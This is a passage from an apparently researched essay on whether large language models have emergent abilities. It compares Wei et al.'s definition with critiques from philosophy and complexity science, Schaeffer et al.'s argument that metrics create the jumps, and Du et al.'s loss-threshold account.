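Wei and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability emerges can vary between models. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scores above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, score close to chance, even though it used less training compute than either. PaLM's training text contained more programming code and more languages than LaMDA's, and PaLM splits numbers into single digits. These differences may explain the result, but nobody has tested which ones matter, because training a large model to test each would cost too much. In another study, a short extra stage of training with a different objective was enough to produce emergent performance on several BIG-Bench tasks.

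Techniques can also become useful in smaller models. Soon after the first results on instruction tuning, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then combined further training with human feedback to produce a 1.3-billion-parameter model that human raters preferred to much larger ones. Across all models, it is false that the larger ones can do those 14 tasks and the smaller ones cannot, so the definition works only within a family of models that share a design and training data. A threshold for arithmetic therefore describes a particular family, such as GPT-3 or PaLM, rather than the task itself.

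LaMDA's loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was already falling at scales where its scores were still flat. On the three of these tasks that require a written answer, the loss began to fall faster at about the scale where the scores rose. Wei et al. conclude that small models improve in ways the scores don't measure, but that the loss does not explain the jump in scores or predict where it will occur.

For the other three tasks, which are multiple-choice, the falling loss is weaker evidence of hidden progress than it seems, because the loss on the wrong answers fell as well. The survey attributes this to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model answers questions with two options. It always gives one option a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, but picks the favoured option at random. Its average loss on the right answers is 2.31. A larger model that always gives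 both options 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Its loss is much lower, but it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the survey's data, the average probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged only at a certain scale, where accuracy also rose substantially.

Wei and colleagues also accept that all-or-nothing scoring partly explains the jumps, because it hides gradual progress, but they raise three objections. Jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there are no partly correct answers. On problems with several steps, strict scoring of the final answer does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance. On three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers, the jump remained under every metric the benchmark provides, including some that reward partial matches. The classification objection is weaker than it looks, because accuracy on a multiple-choice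 question also changes only when the right option overtakes the others.

### Other meanings of the word

Researchers use the survey's definition most, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Havlík quotes a list by Rogers and Luccioni that includes three other definitions: a property that a model has without explicit training for it, one that it learned from its pre-training data, and one that appears sharply and unpredictably.

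The last of these is close to what Wei et al. meant, but it leaves out model size, so it could also cover a sudden gain during the training of a single model. Learning from pre-training data is a much weaker condition, which almost everything a language model can do would meet.

Defining an emergent ability as one that a model wasn't explicitly trained for classifies some abilities differently from the survey's definition. GPT-3 set a record on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, without training on that test. This meets the "not explicitly trained" definition but not the survey's, because GPT-3's scores had risen smoothly with scale. Adding eight-digit numbers with a scratchpad meets only the survey's definition, since the ability appears only above a threshold but the models were trained to do it. The table applies three meanings of "emergent" to four cases. One case is OthelloGPT, a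 small model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found an internal representation of the board in this model.

| Case | Wei and colleagues | No explicit training | New internal organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic in GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Not shown by scores |
| TriviaQA in GPT-3 | No | Yes | Not shown by scores |
| Eight-digit addition with a scratchpad | Yes | No | Not shown by scores |
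| Board representation in OthelloGPT | No, scale was not varied | Yes | Possibly |

Havlík, a philosopher, agrees that the abilities of language models are emergent but rejects the survey's reason for saying so. He calls its definition too phenomenological, meaning that it describes the shape of a curve and ignores the processes that produce it. He argues that if developers had only ever trained large models, nobody could have called any ability emergent, although the abilities and their causes would be the same. So researchers need small models to discover a threshold, but the threshold could exist even if nobody looked for it.

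Havlík's own account relies on what the philosopher Mark Bedau calls weak emergence. A property of a system is weakly emergent if the only way to derive it from the behaviour of the parts is to simulate the whole. Havlík argues that a network's abilities are weakly emergent because knowing what each artificial neuron does is not enough to work out what the trained network can do. That is plausible, but it applies to smooth gains on TriviaQA as much as to sudden gains in arithmetic. It therefore cannot replace the survey's definition for anyone who wants to know why the two curves differ.

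### The objection from complexity science

Krakauer and colleagues argue that a jump in accuracy is the wrong kind of evidence for emergence. In complexity science, emergence means that a system has become organised in a way that permits a simpler description. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, without knowing the position and speed of every molecule. Fluid dynamics relates these quantities to one another without referring to molecules. Researchers call such quantities coarse-grained, and they call a theory that uses only these an effective theory. The shift from molecules to a fluid does not have to be abrupt.

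They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Adding more components produces a new organisation that allows a simpler description.
- A rapid or discontinuous change produces such an organisation.
- The system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
- It develops a new set of basic elements with which it encodes regularities.
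- What it has acquired on one task helps it to solve different ones.

For a language model, this would mean finding a few internal variables that explain a particular ability without tracking billions of separate parameters. Test scores cannot establish that such variables exist. Even OthelloGPT is only a possible case. A later study described its board representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there is only weak evidence that the model uses that representation to choose legal moves.

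The standard is harder to meet for trained systems. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple components such as water molecules produce complex behaviour by interacting, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system takes in structure from a complex environment. Language models are knowledge-in systems because training adjusts every parameter to fit an enormous amount of human writing, so an impressive ability might simply reflect what was in the text. They give the example of an unfinished computer program that starts to work only when a programmer adds the last control loop, a jump in performance that nobody would call emergent.

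They also question the comparison with phase transitions. In physics, a single quantity, such as temperature, usually drives a transition. Scale can be plotted as one number, but it reflects billions of interacting parameters and a huge body of text. It is also unclear whether language models have distinct phases.

### What a defender can answer

The simplest reply is that Wei and colleagues never claimed to use the word as complexity scientists do. They noted that people use "emergence" in many ways and chose a narrow meaning for their survey. Krakauer and colleagues also acknowledge that no single definition is accepted. If their objection succeeds, it would change the survey's terminology but not results such as GPT-3's arithmetic scores.

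Some physicists also use the word in a way that suits the survey. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that covers physics, biology and the social sciences, defines an emergent property as one that a system has and its individual parts lack. McKenzie applies this to language models because large ones have abilities that they were not designed for and that small ones lack. He adds that one can compare a system with a random arrangement of its parts, which resembles the survey's comparison with random guessing. But his review does not support making suddenness part of the definition. The density of water changes abruptly when it boils, but McKenzie sees no difference in kind between liquid and gas, because the right sequence of pressures and temperatures can turn one into the other without any abrupt change. Glasses, by contrast, acquire new properties gradually as they cool. Berti and colleagues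 likewise conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense.

A defender can also point out that the survey's definition is easy to apply because it needs only test scores, which developers often publish. Looking for coarse-grained variables requires access to a model's parameters, as well as methods that are still being developed. Berti and colleagues, who prefer the stricter standard, want researchers to find a simple internal mechanism that tracks the ability, show that interfering with it changes the model's behaviour, and check that it explains this behaviour without reference to individual parameters. They count 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue and report that most remain untested in this way, so it is not yet known whether these abilities involve a new internal organisation.

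These replies justify the survey's use of the word "emergent" better than its comparison with phase transitions. In physics, an abrupt change in one measurement usually comes with a change in the material that other measurements can confirm, such as molecules becoming ordered when water freezes. The survey mostly reports a single score for each model, and where it also reports the loss, the loss was already improving before the score rose. Because the definition relies on test scores, two researchers who score the same answers by different rules could also disagree about whether an ability is emergent, and they couldn't use the definition to settle it.

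## Can the choice of metric produce the jumps?

Test scores depend on the metric used to mark the answers as well as on the answers themselves. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric explains many of the reported jumps. In their account, larger models get each token of an answer right a little more often, and the metric makes this gradual improvement look sudden. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference.

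The BIG-Bench team had already noticed that accuracy on a task can jump while the loss does not, and Wei and colleagues had accepted that all-or-nothing scoring explains part of the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues turned this explanation into a mathematical model and tested its predictions.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Suppose a model's loss on each token of the right answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

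loss = (c/N)^a

Here c and a are positive constants. There is no irreducible loss, which is reasonable for a task like arithmetic, where the question determines the answer. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, that probability is

p = e^(−loss) = e^(−(c/N)^a)

If the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, p is also its per-token accuracy.

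Exact match requires all L tokens of the answer to be right. If every token has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, then

exact match ≈ p^L = e^(−L(c/N)^a)

Token edit distance gives partial credit. It is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. If each digit is a token and the model writes 1043 instead of 1053, the distance is 1, while exact match gives a score of 0. When all errors are replacements, the expected distance is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

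The next table applies these formulas to a ten-token answer, using the illustrative constants c = 1 billion and a = 0.5.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Per-token accuracy p | Exact match, ten tokens | Edit distance, ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% | 6.3 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 4% | 2.7 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 97% | 73% | 0.3 |

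The per-token accuracy doubles between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, but exact match stays near zero. Between 10 billion and 100 billion, per-token accuracy rises by only 17 points, while exact match rises by 33. A researcher who saw only the exact-match scores of the two smaller models would probably not expect the largest model's score.

The exact-match scores of the two largest models, 37 and 73 percent, are also the per-token accuracies of the two smallest. This is because multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(1/a), so a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it steeper. Every curve in this model has a flat start and a steep rise, and the steepness depends only on a. The steep part lies below the range of model sizes that researchers test when answers are short and within it when they are long.

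### Multiple choice and the Brier score

Jumps on multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the model only has to choose one option. For a single question, BIG-Bench's "multiple choice grade" stays at 0 until the right option becomes the most probable, then jumps to 1.

The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to judge forecasts, has no such step. For each question, the tester subtracts each option's true value (1 for the right option and 0 for the others) from the probability the model gave it, squares the differences and adds them up. The score is the average of these sums over all questions, and lower is better. When there are only two options, Schaeffer and colleagues count just the right one, which halves the score without changing the shape of the curve.

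In the earlier example, three models give the right one of four options probabilities of 0.10, 0.24 and 0.31. If the second model splits the remaining probability as 0.30, 0.23 and 0.23, and the first and third split theirs evenly, the Brier scores are 1.08, 0.77 and 0.63. Like the loss, the Brier score improves most between the first two models, although both get a grade of 0.

Under multiple-choice grading, each question switches abruptly from wrong to right, but the average score jumps sharply only if most questions switch at about the same model size. Suppose a test has two options per question, and the probability of the right option follows a bell curve across questions. If the standard deviation is 0.01, raising the average probability from 0.48 to 0.52 raises the score from 2 to 98 percent. If it is 0.10, the same change raises the score only from 42 to 58 percent.

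Like the loss, the Brier score can improve without any gain in ability. If a model that guesses between two options lowers its confidence from 0.99 to 0.5, its average squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25.

### Small tests and missing model sizes

Exact match also makes small tests misleading, because it turns a modest per-token accuracy into a tiny score. A test with n questions can only measure accuracy in steps of 1/n, which Schaeffer and colleagues call its resolution. If a model has a per-token accuracy of 20 percent and answers have five tokens, its expected exact-match score is about 0.03 percent, so it will almost always score zero on a test of 100 questions.

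A model can score zero on an exact-match test and still predict individual tokens better than chance. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave every size of GPT-3 the same 2,000 random problems for each arithmetic task and required the exact answer. On five-digit addition, the six smallest models got none right, the 13-billion-parameter model got one and the largest got 186. A model with a true accuracy of 0.15 percent still has about a 5 percent chance of getting none of 2,000 right. If the answer consisted of five independent tokens, that accuracy would mean a per-token accuracy of 0.27, well above the 0.10 expected from guessing digits.

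Gaps between the tested model sizes have a similar effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI gave the public access to four sizes of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, a gap similar to the one in the Gopher family.

### A check on three-digit addition

Writers on emergence often quote three-digit addition scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent. These are correct after rounding, but the smallest of the three models tested has 6.7 billion parameters, not the six billion that Krakauer and colleagues give. The full results from Brown and colleagues cover eight model sizes. The last column of the table is the cube root of the score, which would be the per-token accuracy if every answer had three independent tokens.

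| Parameters | Right answers out of 2,000 | Exact match | Implied per-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3 | 0.15% | 0.11 |
| 350 million | 9 | 0.45% | 0.17 |
| 760 million | 6 | 0.30% | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 11 | 0.55% | 0.18 |
| 2.7 billion | 15 | 0.75% | 0.20 |
| 6.7 billion | 18 | 0.90% | 0.21 |
| 13 billion | 168 | 8.4% | 0.44 |
| 175 billion | 1,608 | 80.4% | 0.93 |

The three largest models fit the explanation well. Exact match rises by 26 points per tenfold increase in size between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and by 64 points between 13 billion and 175 billion. Over the same two ranges, growth in the implied per-token accuracy slows from 0.80 to 0.44 per tenfold increase. So the rise in exact match from 8 to 80 percent, the most striking part of the curve, doesn't require the underlying skill to improve faster.

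The smaller models fit less well. The implied accuracy rises by only 0.09 between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, a 54-fold increase, and then by 0.23 when the model size less than doubles. Sampling error is too small to explain this, since 18 right answers out of 2,000 are compatible with a per-token accuracy between about 0.17 and 0.24. Converting the scores therefore moves the jump to a smaller model size but does not remove it. The jump is larger with one solved example in the prompt instead of 50. The three largest models then score 0.95, 15.4 and 65.5 percent, which implies per-token accuracies of 0.21, 0.54 and 0.87.

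The same data can test the power law. In the model above, the negative logarithm of exact match equals L(c/N)^a, so on log-log axes it should fall along a straight line with slope −a. For GPT-3, it falls from 6.50 at 125 million parameters to 4.71 at 6.7 billion, which gives an exponent a of 0.08. It then falls to 2.48 at 13 billion and 0.22 at 175 billion, which gives an exponent of about 0.94. The number of tokens per answer, assumed above to be three, cancels out of this calculation.

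An exponent of 0.08 is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for the loss on ordinary text. But with an exponent that small, the model would have to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁷ for exact match to rise from 1 to 80 percent, and GPT-3 covered that range with a factor of 26. So if the loss on arithmetic followed the scaling law for ordinary text, scoring by exact match could not explain the jump by itself. The loss on the sums must also have fallen much faster than the loss on ordinary text, at least above 6.7 billion parameters. This is consistent with the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues, who chose the power law only as an illustration and require only that the loss fall smoothly and predictably. But it shows that we need separate evidence that a task's loss falls smoothly.

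### What the independence assumption hides

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent and that the error rate varies between tokens. They assume otherwise because the resulting curves look like the published ones. These assumptions are reasonable for explaining the general shape of a jump, but less safe for inferring per-token accuracy from an exact-match score.

Suppose a model gets half of all three-token answers completely right and the other half completely wrong. Its per-token accuracy is 0.5, so the formula predicts an exact match of 12.5 percent, but the real figure is 50 percent. Without the independence assumption, an exact-match score A only places the per-token accuracy between A, if every wrong answer is wrong in all three tokens, and 1 − (1 − A)/3, if every wrong answer contains a single error. The bounds for the three largest GPT-3 models are:

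| Parameters | Lowest possible per-token accuracy | Independent tokens | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 13 billion | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| 175 billion | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The actual per-token accuracy could therefore have risen smoothly across all eight models or jumped as sharply as the exact-match score, and only the models' answers could show which happened.

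Some evidence suggests that errors in arithmetic are linked. Brown and colleagues inspected GPT-3's wrong answers and found that the model had often failed to carry a 1. A model with this fault would do well on sums without carrying and badly on the rest, so its errors would cluster in particular problems.

Later work on other tasks also finds the independence assumption too simple. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) treats a wrong token as the result of small internal errors that add up until they cross a threshold. If these errors were independent, accuracy would fall exponentially with the length of the answer, but the analysis suggests they are correlated, particularly when the text in the prompt comes from a limited set. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement in which only 9 percent of the tokens in ordinary text mattered for performance on downstream tasks. Loss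 on those tokens closely tracked task performance, while loss on the other 91 percent was almost unrelated to it. Averaging over all tokens could therefore hide a sharp change in the few that matter. This concern applies more to long written answers than to arithmetic, because every digit of a sum matters.

It is also unclear what should count as a unit. GPT-3's tokenizer does not split numbers into single digits, according to MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, so a three-digit answer may have fewer than three tokens. But tokens may not be the right unit either. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that models such as Llama 3 8B process sums digit by digit internally, even though they have multi-digit tokens such as "147". Llama 3 8B got every problem right on that study's addition test. It has fewer parameters than the GPT-3 model that scored 8 percent, but its developers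 used more than twice the training compute of the largest GPT-3.

### Rescoring GPT-3's answers

In their first experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues collected new answers from the GPT-3 family, including the InstructGPT versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and gave two solved examples in each prompt. Because they had the answers, they could score the same ones in different ways without inferring the per-token accuracy.

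Their explanation led to three predictions. First, a metric that gives partial credit should show smooth improvement. Second, a larger test set should reveal small but nonzero exact-match scores where the scores had seemed to be zero. Third, as answers get longer, exact match should fall geometrically, while edit distance should rise roughly in proportion to answer length.

All three predictions held, at least approximately. When answers had four or five digits, performance jumped with model size under exact match, but the same outputs improved gradually under token edit distance. On the enlarged tests, even the smallest models scored above chance, and their accuracy fell with answer length at roughly the rate the formula predicts.

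The larger tests are good evidence that small models do not completely lack the ability. The smallest models get some sums right, and their scores rise with size, so the flat part of the curve on these tasks comes partly from small tests and a linear axis. The rescored curves are weaker evidence of smoothness. They use four model sizes and leave out the 13-billion-parameter model, where the published three-digit scores bend most, so they cannot show what happens between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Partial credit can also reward digits that are easy to guess, such as the last digit of a product.

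The experiment did not test forecasting either. Its predictions were about how the curves would change with the metric, the size of the test and the length of the answer. A more direct test of whether the improvement is predictable would have been to fit a curve to the smaller models' scores and use it to predict the score of a larger one.

### Which metrics show jumps in BIG-Bench?

Other developers had not made their models available for this kind of test, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results on BIG-Bench. Emergent abilities should appear under any reasonable metric if they are properties of particular models and tasks, but mainly under discontinuous or strongly nonlinear metrics if the metric creates them.

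To search for jumps automatically, the group used an emergence score that the BIG-Bench team had defined. It applies to the scores y₁, y₂ and so on of one model family, in order of size:

emergence score = sign × (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

The emergence score is the range of the models' scores divided by the median step, where a step is the difference between the scores of two neighbouring models. It is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one, and negative if it is smaller. The emergence score is large when, for example, most steps are tiny and one is huge. GPT-3's three-digit addition scores range over 80.25 points and have a median step of 0.25, so their emergence score is 321. The implied per-token accuracies for the same models give an emergence score of only about 25.

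The formula has several weaknesses:

- It ignores the size of the gain. Six models that score 25.0, 25.1, 25.0, 25.1, 25.2 and 28.0 percent get an emergence score of 30, more than the per-token accuracies in the GPT-3 example, although the largest model is barely above chance on a four-option test.
- It depends on how many models the developers tested. If the scores rise in equal steps, four models give 3 and eight models give 7.
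- It uses the order of the model sizes but not the distances between them. A large step after a 26-fold increase in size counts the same as one after a doubling.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that a high score only suggests emergence. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, which task creators chose as the main measures of success, at most five showed possible emergence by this score.

The group therefore also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 survey, had compiled by hand. The cases on the list involved only four of the 39 metrics, and two of those metrics, multiple choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases.

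The explanation predicts this pattern, but the counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often each metric is used. Several of the 39 metrics, such as the gender bias scores, suit only a few specialised tasks, so there were few chances to observe a jump with them. Multiple choice grade and exact match suit many more tasks. The 92 percent figure would be stronger evidence if these two metrics accounted for a much smaller share of all BIG-Bench results.

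A direct comparison avoids this problem. BIG-Bench includes the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, so Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump under multiple choice grade, and the jumps disappeared. Because the models and tasks stayed the same, only the metric can explain the difference between the two curves. But a smooth Brier curve does not by itself prove that the ability grew smoothly. It may partly reflect less extreme probabilities in larger models, which Wei and colleagues had found in LaMDA's outputs.

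Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that a search through BIG-Bench could find some jumps by chance alone, because there are at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, but their figures multiply to about 88,000, and few tasks can use all 40 metrics. Even so, a researcher who searches thousands of noisy curves for sudden rises should expect to find a few.

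### Producing jumps in image models

In the third set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues reversed the procedure. They trained families of image models whose performance improves smoothly, then chose metrics that would make the improvement look sudden. They picked vision because they knew of no reports of abrupt gains there.

One family was autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then try to reconstruct it. The group trained them on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs. As the networks grew, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly. The group then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. With suitable cutoffs, this share stayed near zero for the smaller networks and rose sharply for larger ones. If most images have similar errors, a small improvement can move many of them below the cutoff.

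In the other experiments, a network had to classify several images correctly to earn any credit. Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, classified handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset in sequences of up to five. An older type of network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset in sets of up to ten. In both cases, accuracy on single images improved gradually, but the score for getting every image right rose abruptly. The digits are unrelated to each other, so the formula p^L is a good approximation here. A network that classifies 80 percent of single digits correctly would get all ten right 11 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent of the time at 90 percent accuracy and 82 percent of the time at 98 percent accuracy.

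These experiments show that a metric can create a jump in the scores of models that improve smoothly. The resulting curves look much like published examples from MMLU and BIG-Bench, but those examples may have a different cause, since a real change inside a model could produce a curve of the same shape.

### How much does the paper claim?

Schaeffer and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in some parts of the paper than in others. In one figure caption they write that metrics create emergent abilities, but in the abstract they write only that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models". They are most careful in the limitations section, where they write that they do not claim large language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of those reported earlier seem to be products of the analysis. Krakauer and colleagues also read the result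 as covering only some of the abilities in the survey.

Schaeffer and colleagues define emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable changes in a model's outputs, whereas the survey by Wei and colleagues defined them by test scores. GPT-3's three-digit addition still meets the survey's definition after the tester rescores it, because the exact-match score is still near zero for small models and 80 percent for the largest. But the jump in that score no longer implies an equally abrupt change in what the models write.

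The paper also doesn't show that continuous metrics are the right ones to use. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend them for forecasting, but accept that the best metric depends on what people want from a model. For example, someone who needs a correct total has little use for a sum with one wrong digit. The researchers knew of no studies on whether human judgments of quality also have thresholds.

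They also left open what causes any remaining jumps. They could not rescore the answers of PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla because those models were private, and they thought it possible that some abilities really do appear abruptly while others only seem to. Later studies have reported jumps that remain after a change of metric. For example, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found a tipping point on MMLU even with the Brier score.

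## Which jumps remain when the metric is changed?

Schaeffer and colleagues made the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic and in several LaMDA tasks disappear by changing the metric. Some critics accept the smooth curves but consider them irrelevant, because people need completely correct answers. Others argue that the smoother metrics measure something other than the ability, or that some jumps remain even with those metrics.

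### Why exact answers matter

Jason Wei replied to the metric explanation in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric, but argues that someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. Although 37 may be closer than −2.591, he considers any rule for giving it partial credit arbitrary. He adds that because researchers work to raise benchmark scores, a benchmark should score the behaviour people want.

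This is a good reason to report exact match, but it doesn't show that the model changed abruptly. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives the analogy of an athlete who jumps a little higher each week, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises suddenly. If her jumps have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, raising their average from 90 to 110 centimetres raises her success rate from 2 to 98 percent. The success rate matters in a race, but the height of her jumps is a better guide to how she has changed.

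Windows on Theory argues that not every emergent ability is a mirage. Many real tasks, such as long chains of reasoning, require success at every step, and the steps may be unknown until someone has solved the task. If researchers cannot identify the steps, they cannot switch to a smoother metric, and the sudden success will surprise them even though each step improved gradually.

Researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* disagreed about how much the metric explains. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior member of Schaeffer's group, said the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected that the group had not explained how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt gain, or when. Xia Hu of Rice University predicted that larger models would have emergent abilities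 in any case, because they would borrow knowledge from other tasks.

Alex Tamkin of Anthropic objected more directly that jumps also occur on single-step tasks and under continuous metrics. A one-token answer involves no product of probabilities that could turn a gradual gain into a sudden one, and a continuous metric has no cut-off that could have the same effect.

### When a smoother metric measures something else

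A score can also improve for reasons that have little to do with the ability. Berti and colleagues criticise token edit distance for this. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, an answer of 2724 has an edit distance of only 1, although it is off by 7,000. An answer of 9699 is off by only 25 but has an edit distance of 3. Edit distance is a poor measure of how useful an answer is, but Schaeffer and colleagues used it to see how often the model gets individual tokens right, and for that purpose the size of the numerical error doesn't matter.

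The problem is more serious for the Brier score, where lower is better. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compare two imaginary models that ignore the question on a test with four options, each right equally often. One model always gives option A a probability of 1, so it scores 0 when A is right and 2 when A is wrong, an average of 1.5. The other gives every option a probability of 0.25 and always scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither model can tell a right option from a wrong one. Du and colleagues conclude that only scores below 0.75 count as progress on such a test.

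A Brier score below 0.75 shows that the model has learned something about the questions, because no fixed set of probabilities can do better. But an overconfident model can score above 0.75 even if it has learned something. For example, a model that always gives one option a probability of 1 and is right half the time has a Brier score of 1.0, although its accuracy is twice the chance level.

Du and colleagues used the same reasoning to reinterpret the smooth LaMDA curves. The published scores on the four rescored tasks are so low that Du's group suspects Schaeffer's group divided them by the number of options. Guessing would then score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five, and only the largest LaMDA model does better than that. If this is right, the smooth part of each curve may only reflect models becoming less overconfident.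 However, the division is conjecture, and a single model that beats guessing can't show how suddenly the ability appeared. Berti and colleagues add that one of the four tasks, on Swahili and English proverbs, had not shown a jump under the original metric either.

Du's group makes a similar objection to a study by Xia and colleagues, who found that the perplexity of the right options falls smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. The perplexity of the wrong options also falls, and the two diverge only at the end of training, so a metric for multiple-choice questions has to compare the right option with the others.

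### Models compared at equal loss

Du and colleagues also trained more than 30 models of their own. They compared models by pre-training loss instead of by size or compute, because models trained with the same compute can end at different losses. All their models had the same design, tokenizer, and mixture of English and Chinese training text.

The three models in the main experiment had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 3 trillion, 3 trillion and 2.5 trillion tokens respectively. About every 43 billion tokens, each model was saved and tested on 12 datasets, six in each of two languages. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, were trained on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens, with the learning-rate schedule matched to the length of each run.

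Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, models of different sizes had indistinguishable scores on TriviaQA. On eight of the datasets, including TriviaQA, HellaSwag and RACE, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell.

The other four tasks were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. All 28 smaller models were still near the guessing level. RACE, like MMLU and C-Eval, consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, so the format alone does not explain the difference. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tasks are harder. RACE supplies the article that its questions are about, while MMLU requires broad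 knowledge.

When MMLU and C-Eval were rescored with two continuous metrics, the average probability of the right option stayed at the guessing level until the loss reached the threshold, and then rose. The Brier score began improving earlier but stayed at 0.75 or worse until the same point.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the scoring rule alone creates the jump on these two tests. If the models had slowly been getting better at telling right options from wrong ones, the average probability they gave the right option should have risen gradually too. But Du and colleagues overstate their results when they write that continuous metrics "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". They did not rescore GSM8K, where exact match could still hide gradual progress. And scores climbed gradually as the loss fell past the threshold, so the results show a point where improvement begins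 rather than a sudden large gain.

The evidence for the threshold also comes from few independent cases. Only the three largest training runs crossed it, and all three used the same training text. C-Eval is similar to MMLU, and the Chinese word problems are translations of the English ones, so it is less surprising that all four datasets share a threshold. Du's group also found tipping points on three BIG-Bench tasks. Published results for LLaMA and Pythia, a family of small open models, mostly confirm that models with equal loss get equal scores. They can't be used to test the threshold, because the largest Pythia model does no better than guessing on MMLU and Meta did not release copies of LLaMA saved during training.

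### Trading model size for text

Du and colleagues propose to redefine emergence in terms of loss: an ability is emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. They write the performance above the guessing level as

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f(L) grows as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of text D, a model needs a minimum size N to bring the loss below η. If D can vary too, any combination of N and D that brings the loss below η is enough, so developers can trade one for the other.

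The table illustrates this with Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted Chinchilla formula and a threshold of 2.2. Each row is a combination that just reaches the threshold.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 trillion | about 1,000 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| 6 billion | 109 billion | 18 | 3.9 × 10²¹ |
| 32 billion | 40 billion | 1.3 | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

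The 6-billion-parameter model reaches the threshold loss of 2.2 with the least compute because it is close to compute-optimal. If abilities depend only on loss, Chinchilla's division of compute between parameters and training text also reaches any ability's threshold with the least compute. With the same 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a 32-billion-parameter model would end at a loss of 2.28 and lack the ability. A smaller model can compensate for its size with more text, but below about 820 million parameters, no amount of text would bring the loss down to 2.2.

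The loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so these numbers are not forecasts. The formula would give Du's 6-billion-parameter model, trained on 250 billion tokens, a loss of 2.15, but that model still scored at chance on all four tasks.

The new definition handles some cases better than the survey's. LLaMA 13B outperforms GPT-3 on MMLU, although it has a thirteenth of the parameters and took less compute to train. This result fits a threshold in loss better than one in model size. However, the two models' losses are not directly comparable, because their developers used different text. Du and colleagues suggest testing all models on a shared public text and adjusting for vocabulary. Even then, equal loss may not mean equal ability. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but differed greatly on downstream tasks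 after a change in the data distribution.

### Easy and hard questions

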